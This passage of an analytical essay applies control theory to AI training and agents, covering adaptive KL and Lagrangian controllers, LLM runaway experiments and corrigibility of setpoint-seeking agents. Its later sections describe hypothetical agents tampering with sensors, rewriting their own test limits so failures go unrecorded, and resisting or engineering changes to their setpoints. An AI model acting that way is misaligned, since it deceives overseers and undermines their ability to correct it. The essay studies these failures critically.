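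reward = score − *β* × log(*π*/*ρ*).

Here *π* is the probability the model in training gives to the text it has just written, and *ρ* is the probability the original model gives to the same text. The average of log(*π*/*ρ*) is the *KL divergence* between the two models, measured in nats. In one experiment the target was 8 nats over a continuation of 24 tokens. At that divergence, the trained model typically gives each token it writes about 1.4 times the probability the original would.

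With a fixed *β*, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence and let the code find *β*:

*e* = (KL − target)/target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2,

next *β* = *β* × (1 + 0.1 × *e*).

If the target is 8 nats and the divergence is 12, the error is 50 per cent. The cut-off reduces it to 20 per cent, so *β* rises by 2 per cent. At that rate *β* takes 35 steps to double, so one unusual batch of text can't change it much.

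This is integral control, although Ziegler and colleagues call it a proportional controller. Each step multiplies the previous *β*, so the logarithm of *β* is roughly a running sum of past errors. If the loop settles, the divergence will be at the target, whatever value of *β* that takes.

The controller also corrects divergence that is too low. If the divergence is only 5 nats, *β* falls until the model moves further from the original, so the model ends up using its whole allowance. Holding the divergence at a target suits a comparison between runs, but a ceiling would make more sense as a safety measure, because moving further from the original made the text less natural in these experiments, even as it raised the score.

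Without a controller, developers have to find *β* by trial. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, people gave poor ratings to models trained with *β* set to 0 or 2, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. Developers who use an adaptive controller still need other checks, because the divergence measures how far a model has moved but not whether it moved toward better writing or toward a phrase that the reward model overrates. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combines an adaptive controller with a rule to discard any run that ends with a divergence above 20, because higher values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

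### Putting a price on a limit

Developers who want a limit rather than a setpoint often use a *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent earns reward and also incurs a cost, for example each time a robot touches a hazard, and its average cost per attempt must not exceed a limit. Training maximizes

reward − *λ* × cost,

and after each round the code adjusts the multiplier *λ*:

next *λ* = *λ* + *K* × (cost − limit), but never below zero.

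The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *λ* as a learned penalty for violating the limit. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall once the agent is well within it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this rule is integral control, because *λ* adds up past violations. An integrator alone responds late. Suppose that learning to earn reward raises the cost by 5 each round, that each unit of *λ* lowers it by 5, and that the limit is 25. Then

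next cost = cost + 5 × (1 − *λ*).

The table starts when the cost first reaches the limit, with *λ* at zero and *K* = 0.02. The last column adds a proportional term, 0.1 × (cost − limit), to the multiplier.

| Round | *λ*, integral only | Cost, integral only | Cost with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 41 | 31 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 24 | 27 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 9 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 26 | 25 |
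| 25 | 1.24 | 41 | 25 |

With the integral rule alone, the multiplier peaks at about 2 just as the cost returns to the limit. This drives the cost down to 9 before the multiplier falls, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag in a simulated four-legged robot. The proportional term responds to the present violation before the sum builds up. In the example, it lowers the peak cost from 41 to 32, and the oscillation dies out.

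A third term, proportional to the latest rise in cost, can increase *λ* before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falls in cost, so it never slows a return to safety. Suppose its coefficient is 0.2 and the cost has just climbed from 15 to 20. The proportional term contributes −0.5 and the new term +1, so *λ* is 0.5 and the cost next rises by 2.5 instead of 5. With all three terms, the rule is a PID controller.

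Stooke and colleagues tested these rules on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. In most environments, the integral rule caused either oscillation or overshoot with slow recovery. Adding a proportional term damped the swings across a wide range of *K*. A much larger *K* also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Earlier convergence proofs are of limited help with the choice because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the method converges.

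The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the controller's gains by 10, so a controller tuned for one task may respond too slowly in another. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

### How well the remedy works

Later tests of PID multipliers gave less consistent results. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the integral rule and with the paper's own design. That design estimates how much of the change in cost the multiplier does not explain, treats that part as a disturbance and cancels it. It also lowers the target gradually from the starting cost to the limit. The table gives the average cost during training on four driving tasks, with a limit of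 25.

| Task | Integral only | PID | Disturbance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling a track | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| Car, pushing a box | 43 | 34 | 29 |
| Racecar, pushing a box | 36 | 50 | 29 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 84 | 69 | 34 |

PID did better than the integral rule on three tasks and worse on the racecar task. Each figure averages five runs that differed widely, so the racecar result may be due to chance. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the integral rule, even after considerable tuning. In one of its tasks, PID lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost exceeded by only the worst 1 per cent of attempts rose from 64 to 83. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state, had an average cost of 0.2 on the same task.

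Zhang and colleagues say their method removes the trial and error of PID tuning. It seems less sensitive to tuning, but when they varied one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 on another racecar task, the average cost went from 15 to 40. The two older rules averaged 46 and 53 on that task, so every setting did better, but only some kept the cost within the limit.

Even a perfectly working multiplier controls only the average cost. On a simulated swimming task, trained agents with PID multipliers had an average cost of 22, below the limit of 25, but exceeded the limit in 28 per cent of their attempts. With the disturbance estimate, the average was 17 and agents exceeded the limit in 14 per cent of attempts. These agents regularly fail Ashby's standard for survival, which requires essential variables to stay within their limits.

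One response is to train a network to supply a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this tends to make the oscillation worse, partly because the network spreads the penalty for a hazard to nearby safe states. The paper proposes adding a term that responds immediately to the current violation, much as proportional control does.

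The form of the objective can also cause swings. For a fixed policy, the violation term is the multiplier *λ* times a number, so the exact best response for *λ* is its maximum when the cost is over the limit and zero when it is under. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective so that the best response can lie in between. Its agents met the cost budget in all six settings tested, but these budgets also apply to the mean.

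### Keeping a model's answers varied

When a language model learns from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, training makes successful solutions more likely. The model becomes more certain of each next token, tries fewer approaches, and may stop improving. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, treat this as a regulation problem. They hold the average entropy of the next token at 0.1 nats, about the uncertainty of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent.

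Their controller relies on a difference between good and bad answers. Training on answers that score above average lowers entropy, and training on those below average raises it. The controller multiplies the weight of the good answers by 1 + *α* and that of the bad ones by 1 − *α*, where

*α* = 1 × (present error) + 0.01 × (sum of past errors),

and the error is the entropy minus its target. If the entropy is 0.3, the first term is 0.2, so good answers count 1.2 times as much as usual and bad answers 0.8 times. An error of 0.02 that lasts 100 steps contributes as much through the second term as through the first. The controller changes the weights only for tokens to which the model gives a probability above 95 per cent, because those affect entropy most and are easy to identify.

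Yang and colleagues prove that the proportional term is enough if the model trains only on answers from its current version. If it reuses answers from an earlier version, a proportional controller leaves a permanent error, and the integral term removes it, as in the heated room. In experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems followed the same order:

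| Training with reused answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No entropy control | 49.3% |
| Proportional control | 52.2% |
| Proportional and integral control | 54.7% |

With fresh answers only, the full controller raised accuracy from 55.2 to 58.7 per cent. These gains are evidence that the setpoint helped on these problems. But Yang and colleagues chose the value of 0.1 by hand and warn that other models and tasks may need a different one.

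The controllers for divergence, cost and entropy are all outside the model. They measure the regulated quantity directly and adjust the training signal, but training still pushes the model to maximize the adjusted score. Their success is therefore no evidence that the trained model will keep a quantity in range when it has to choose the actions itself.

### Language models as regulators

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, which they revised in February 2026, put two language models in that position. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. In the simplest relevant task, a model regulates one internal level by deciding how much to consume at each step:

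next level = level + consumption + random shift.

The random shift is a whole number from −5 to 3, so on average the level falls by 1 per step. Consumption can't be negative, so a model can raise the level but must wait for it to fall. The model receives the level and its full history of actions and rewards, and replies with a number. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per task.

The model receives several separate reward signals, not their sum. One equals the amount consumed. The others are penalties that apply only when the level is more than 10 units above or below the target, and they equal 10 points per unit of distance from the target. For example, the penalty is zero at 10 units above the target and 110 points at 11 units.

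Both models mostly held a single level near its target. The second task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100, its own random shifts and its own rewards. Some runs went well to the end, but in others a model began to push one level up without limit. Three runs of GPT-4o mini show how this happened:

- In one, the model kept both levels within 10 units of their targets for most of the first 41 steps. It then consumed something for the second level at every remaining step, and finished 227 units above that target.
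- In another, the second level was 48 units too high at step 62. The model waited while it fell to 31, then began adding 5 at nearly every step, and finished 131 units too high.
- In the worst, the model started adding 15, 20, 25 and so on from step 31, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the second level was 10,984 units above its target.

In the worst run, the first level stayed within about 10 units of its target almost throughout, so the model could still regulate. The penalty for the second level reached about 110,000 points per step, compared with a consumption reward of 325. Claude 3.5 Haiku also pushed levels far past their targets in some runs. In a milder failure, it used almost exclusively actions 0 and 7, which is a crude way to correct an error of 2.

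In another task, which had no target range, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each unit earned less reward as its total grew, and the models lost reward for imbalance between the totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first total from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the end, the same 10 units would have earned nearly seven times as much reward on the smaller total, before counting the penalty. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't prevent all such runs.

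### What could explain the runaways

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models can drift toward maximizing a single unbounded quantity, even when the task is bounded and has several objectives. The logs are clear evidence that this happens, but much weaker evidence of how often or why.

The paper gives no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, that averages over many runs hide the moment when each run goes wrong and cancel out cases in which different levels run away. That is a good reason not to average the paths, but anyone can still count the failed runs, because the raw logs are public. With only ten runs per model, the count would have a wide margin of error, and results for two models from 2024 would not establish how the models of late 2026 behave.

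The instructions were also less direct than "keep both levels in range". They mentioned targets and the lack of a penalty for small deviations, but the stated task was to learn from the results and "optimise for the best rewards". One of those rewards increased with every unit consumed. If a model added the signals together, this reward couldn't justify a runaway, since going from 10 to 11 units above the target gained 1 point and lost 110. But the model had to work out how to combine the signals, and the consumption reward stayed positive however far the level rose. A version without that reward would show how much this matters.

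Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations but test none of them. Models might fall back on maximization because of their reinforcement learning, or pursue one objective and neglect the rest because their training added rewards together. Long repetition might also shift a model's internal state. Finally, a model might continue the pattern of its own earlier replies instead of responding to the levels.

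That last idea fits the worst run at least as well as maximization does, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy series for a text predictor to continue. It also fits a run in a harvesting task where the amounts did not keep growing. GPT-4o mini repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 in order until step 100, although the stock had long since reached its maximum of 20 and the model could have taken more.

An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations by deleting the history, because the present levels contain all the information a model needs to act well. If the runaways stop, the model was probably copying its own earlier actions. If the model keeps adding to a level that is already far too high, copying can't be the whole cause. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) proposed this test, along with periodic reminders of the task, a return to an earlier point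 in the conversation after a failure, and an automatic index of how often and how early runs go wrong.

The same tests matter for design because the fix depends on the cause. A shorter history, or an ordinary controller to choose the numbers, might be enough to fix a runaway caused by copying, but a learned tendency to maximize would require different training. In either case, a simple check outside the model could have stopped the worst run early, because the correct response to a level above its range was always zero.

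### Training agents on their own limits

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models on rewards that fall when a quantity is too high or too low. Most of the existing evidence for such training comes from much smaller systems. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent, for instance, had only two actions and one quantity to regulate.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out how a more general agent could work. The agent tracks internal variables such as energy, heat and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range, and its reward at each step is

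task reward − *λ* × (weighted sum of the deviations from those ranges).

The review also proposes that the internal state should change how randomly the agent chooses. An agent in trouble could cautiously stick to the actions it rates highest, or it could explore more widely, much like the random search of Ashby's homeostat. The review cites biological precedents for both policies but does not test which works better in a machine.

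With a fixed *λ*, success at the task can still make up for serious internal damage, although Candia-Rivera suggests that the formula may prevent this. Suppose a robot's motor should stay below 80 °C, each degree above that counts as 1, and *λ* is 1. A job that gives 15 points per step and heats the motor to 90 °C still leaves 5 points per step after the deduction, so the robot does best to keep working. The designer would need a *λ* above 1.5 for this job and a higher one for a job that gives more points. The penalty for Massiani and colleagues' satellite likewise depended on the rest of its reward.

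Treating *λ* as a Lagrange multiplier could give the right value for each job without the designer having to choose it. But with the integral rule, *λ* rises only after the motor has overheated.

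## Who decides which variables matter and where the limits lie?

A robot can keep its motor below 80 °C only if somebody has decided that the motor's temperature matters and that 80 is the limit. Ashby didn't have to make such decisions in *Design for a Brain*, because an animal's species determines both its essential variables and their limits. He counts them among the few things that an animal's genes must specify to make it ultrastable, and explains how natural selection could build up the rest. If a mutation gives an animal one internal switch that changes its behaviour when it is in distress but not yet near death, the animal is slightly more likely to survive and pass the switch on. Later mutations can add more switches.

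The theory therefore starts from a list of variables that comes from evolution, and it has no method for producing another. The psychologist Mark Muraven faced this gap when he tried to base an AI design on human self-control. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) treats people's most basic goals as innate and acknowledges that psychologists disagree about what they are. Muraven suggests that an AI may not need an exact list as long as it has several conflicting goals "that are aligned with human desires", but someone still has to decide which goals those are.

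Ashby's test for essential variables is to start animals from many different states and see which ones collapse. The test works for a machine when failure is unmistakable. For example, an engineer can heat computer chips until they fail and set the limit a little below that temperature. No such test can determine how long a hospital's scheduling agent may let patients wait, because nothing collapses after a particular number of hours. Patients, staff and the people who pay the bills would all choose different limits.

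The choice of variables also determines what an overseer can find out later. In *The Black Box*, a chapter of his 1956 book, Ashby describes a machine with five states. It moves from *a* to *e*, from *c* to *a* and from *d* to *b*, and it stays at *b* or *e*. One observer can't tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, but still predicts the machine perfectly, because *a* and *d* lead to states that look the same. Ashby wanted to show that partial knowledge can be complete as far as it goes. But if *d* is a state in which somebody gets hurt, this observer can never tell from the records whether it occurred, and will see no failed predictions that might indicate a missing variable.

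People can give an animal a goal that evolution did not by tying that goal to a limit the animal already has. Ashby did this with the homeostat. He decided that unit 2 must not move the same way as unit 1. He then pushed unit 1's magnet, and if unit 2 moved the same way, he forced unit 3 past its limit so that the switches moved. After two such punishments, unit 2 moved the opposite way and kept doing so. An owner who punishes a dog whenever it jumps into a chair uses the same method. Ashby points out that the trainer is then part of the feedback loop. The dog's essential variable is pain, not the state of the chair, so it may learn to stay off the chair only while the owner is at home.

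### A variable and its reading

Strychnine tastes intensely bitter, so animals usually spit it out. A tasteless poison can be just as deadly, but it stimulates no nerve strongly, and the animal chews and swallows as usual. Ashby also describes a seven-year-old girl, reported by Boyd and Nie, who was healthy except that she felt no pain. When she was a year old, an X-ray of her crooked-looking arm showed a recent fracture and dislocation that she had not complained about. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she tore the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. In both cases a variable crossed its limit, but no signal reached the part of the nervous system that changes behaviour.

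The animal and the girl did nothing to cause the missing signal. An agent that understands its sensor could cause one, and an example of Ashby's can be extended to show how. A regulator holds a reading between 0 and 10, where

reading = 5*a* − 20,

so it holds the quantity *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the −20 to +5, the same regulator holds *a* between −1 and 1. Whatever controls the added number therefore controls the goal.

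Ashby's regulator could act only on *a*. Suppose it can also adjust the sensor, and *a* has risen to 9, which gives a reading of 25. Lowering *a* to 5 would lower the reading to 5, but so would leaving *a* at 9 and changing the sensor's offset from −20 to −40. Both actions get the same score if it is based on the reading, so the agent will take whichever is easier. For example, an agent that must keep a cold store at 4 °C could run the compressor all night or put the temperature probe in a glass of cold water. Setting a target range doesn't prevent this, because the false reading falls within the range.

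Ashby argued that the line between an agent and the world it acts on is partly arbitrary, since a sculptor's chisel can count as part of the sculptor or as part of what the sculptor's brain has to control. A sensor can likewise count as part of the agent, but an agent that can move a probe can treat it like anything else in the room.

Muraven wants an agent's feedback to be hard to ignore, resistant to change and not easily replaced by other experiences. He compares tampering with this feedback to drug use, which changes how people feel without bringing them closer to their goals. Designers can make tampering harder by using several kinds of sensor, putting them out of the agent's reach and checking the readings against the compressor's electricity use, but the agent still has an incentive to tamper.

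The incentive could disappear if the agent rated each plan by the temperature it predicts for the food, because the glass of water would not stop the food from spoiling. This works only if the agent's model distinguishes the food from the probe. Training a model only to predict the probe's readings does little to teach it that distinction.

### Who may move the limits?

In an ultrastable machine, the slow loop changes the machine's behaviour but not the limits. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* credits Ashby with a different arrangement, in which the slow loop changes the acceptable region Ω when violations persist.

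Suppose a coding agent must make a program pass 40 tests, and three of them have failed for days. Under Ashby's rule, the agent keeps trying other methods, and the three failures still count as failures. Under the newer rule, it may decide that the specification is at fault and adopt one that requires only 37 passes. This is correct if, for example, two of the tests contradict each other, because an agent with fixed limits would then search forever. But the tests may be right and the agent not good enough, and the number of failures doesn't distinguish the two cases. Once the agent adopts the new specification, it no longer records any failure, so an overseer has less reason to investigate.

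Small revisions also add up. If a $1,000 budget rises by 5 per cent each time the agent persistently overspends, it exceeds $1,600 after ten revisions.

The paper involves humans in some decisions. When violations persist, the agent may reformulate its goal, divide it into new sub-goals or ask a human overseer. A research agent that wants to change its research question must justify the change with evidence and get "explicit confirmation", but the paper doesn't specify from whom. For destructive commands, such as deleting a database table, the agent always needs human approval, however confident it is. Under these rules, an agent would need a person's permission to delete the table, but not necessarily to decide that preserving the data was no longer part of its task. The paper also calls for agents to improve themselves "without requiring human intervention". It notes that few systems yet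 have a slow loop that revises goals, so designers can still decide who controls it.

Requiring a person to approve every change of limits would be safer, because that person may know why the three tests are there. But the agent writes the request, and if it loses points for violations, it has an incentive to make a persuasive case for wider limits. The overseer therefore needs to get the readings and the history of earlier revisions from a source that the agent can't edit.

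Even when an agent controls its own limits, someone still has to choose how they are set. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, rejected the idea that a machine can change its organization by itself. In the homeostat, one level resets the connections of another. Similarly, when an agent revises its limits, one part of it changes the limits of another part according to a rule that came from a designer or from training.

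### Offering 25 to an agent that wants 20

Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that setpoint-seeking agents are naturally easy to correct. Their designers assume that targets may change, so the agents have little reason to plan far ahead. Once every quantity is on target, they have no strong incentive to prevent new tasks. Adding a goal such as "be agreeable" would discourage manipulation. Pihlakas concedes that people still have to work out and test how an agent would come to accept new targets.

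The claim is true of a thermostat, and it was true of Ashby's regulator when someone changed the −20 to +5. Neither predicts the effects of a new setpoint, so neither has a basis for preventing the change.

Even these simple machines can counteract some corrections. When Ashby reversed one link in the homeostat, it reversed another to compensate. He compared this with an experiment in which Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them the wrong way round. After the wound had healed, the two eyes again moved together. If someone tries to correct an ultrastable machine by changing its connections but not its limits, the machine may likewise compensate for the change.

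An agent that plans ahead raises a further problem. Suppose it heats a room, and its score for each hour is minus the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C. It can hold the room at 20 with a typical error of half a degree, which loses it 0.25 points an hour. Its owner now proposes raising the setpoint to 25, which the heater can only just reach, so the typical error would be 1 degree. The table gives the agent's expected total score over the next 100 hours, ignoring warm-up time.

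| How the agent scores the future | Setpoint stays at 20 | Setpoint changes to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| By its present setpoint | −25 | −2,600 |
| By whichever setpoint is in force | −25 | −100 |
| By whichever is in force, plus compensation | −25 | −25 |

In the first row, the agent gains by blocking the change as long as it loses fewer than 2,575 points doing so. It could spend a whole day disabling the dial while the room was 10 degrees off target, lose 2,400 points, and still score higher than if it had accepted the change. Being on target gives it a reason to resist, because it has good results to lose. If a heat wave were going to keep the room at 25 anyway, the new setpoint would barely lower its score.

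A target range removes an agent's resistance to a new setpoint only if the change is small. If every temperature from 18 to 22 carried zero penalty, the agent wouldn't resist a new setpoint of 21, but it would still resist 25. A planning horizon shorter than the time the room takes to warm up would also remove the resistance, but the agent then couldn't prepare for a cold night.

Scoring each hour by the setpoint in force during that hour is closest to what Pihlakas has in mind, and it removes most of the agent's incentive to resist a change of setpoint. The agent still does 75 points better with a setpoint of 20, because 20 is easier to hold. It would do best with a setpoint equal to whatever temperature the room would have had anyway, so it has an incentive to persuade its owner to choose that one. This score therefore rewards the agent for bringing about changes in its own target, which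 Pihlakas wants agents not to do.

The last row uses Stuart Armstrong's proposal of *utility indifference*. When the setpoint changes, the agent receives a constant, here 75 points, equal to what it expected to lose. It then has no reason to prevent the change or to seek it. But an indifferent agent won't give up even one point to keep the dial working. Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that such an agent also has no incentive to make the machines it builds accept correction.

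A designer can make the agent willing to change its target by giving it the goal of holding whatever temperature its owner wants and leaving it unsure what that is. Suppose the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants 20 and a 40 per cent chance that the owner wants 25, and loses 25 points for each hour at the wrong temperature. Ignoring small errors of control, it loses an average of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points an hour if it stays at 20. If the dial shows the owner's real wish 95 per cent of the time, the agent loses only 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 points an hour by following it, so it should protect the dial. But if the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that the owner wants 20, it loses only 0.25 points an hour by staying there and does better to ignore the dial. The agent therefore stays willing to change only while it rates the owner's requests as more reliable than its own estimate.

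The goal of being agreeable would work like a penalty for refusing. For an agent that scores the future by its present setpoint, the penalty would have to exceed 2,575 points here, and more for a larger change or a longer job. The designer would also have to apply the penalty if the agent made itself hard to reach.

### Setpoints that other regulators set

Many setpoints in living things change all the time because other regulators set them. William Powers, an American control theorist, built a theory of behaviour on this idea in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. In his hierarchy, the output of each regulator is the setpoint of the regulators below it. For example, to keep a car in its lane, a driver's brain sets a position for the hands, and a lower regulator sets the muscle tension that will bring them there. The lower regulators don't resist new setpoints, because receiving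 them is part of their normal operation.

If a person changes a setpoint low in the hierarchy, an upper loop may undo the change. Suppose an upper loop keeps someone's skin at 33 °C by adjusting the thermostat, which requires a room temperature of 21 °C. A visitor turns the thermostat up to 25 °C. The skin becomes too warm, so the upper loop lowers the setpoint, removing a quarter of the remaining excess over 21 °C each hour. The setpoint falls to 24 °C after one hour and is within half a degree of 21 °C after eight. To make the change last, the visitor would have to alter the upper loop's target or disconnect that loop from the thermostat.

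Powers put what he called system concepts, such as a person's idea of who they are, at the top of his hierarchy. No higher regulator sets their targets. Powers explained these targets by a separate process of reorganization, which changes the hierarchy at random when certain bodily variables stay away from values the person inherited. This process closely resembles Ashby's slow loop, and evolution again supplies the values.

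Muraven also arranges an agent's goals in a hierarchy and advises making the agent less willing to drop higher goals. A person who wants company and can't reach one friend will try another, and may then post on Facebook. This persistence is useful when the obstacle is accidental, but it also leads the agent to look for a way around a person who is trying to correct it. The highest goals would be the hardest to correct, even though a mistake in them would affect all the goals below.

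Physiologists call a related idea *allostasis*, or stability through change, a term that Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988. In their account, the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts its setpoints in advance. For example, it raises blood pressure for exertion and lets it fall during sleep, rather than holding it at a single value. No bodily quantity ranks above all the others in this scheme. The brain adjusts them all in ways that have served survival and reproduction, so the final standard is again natural selection.

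Sterling and Eyer used allostasis to explain some high blood pressure. If a person must constantly be vigilant, the brain comes to anticipate the need and keeps the pressure high, and the arteries thicken in response. The brain, as regulator, may hold the pressure exactly at its own setpoint while the risk of a stroke rises. A doctor recognizes the danger by using a limit from outside the patient's body, based on what happened to other people with similar readings.

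Designers of an AI could separate setpoints from limits in the same way. A heating agent might move its setpoint anywhere from 18 to 25 °C as the weather and the residents' habits change, but only people could change those limits. The agent would need a person's approval to go to 30 °C.
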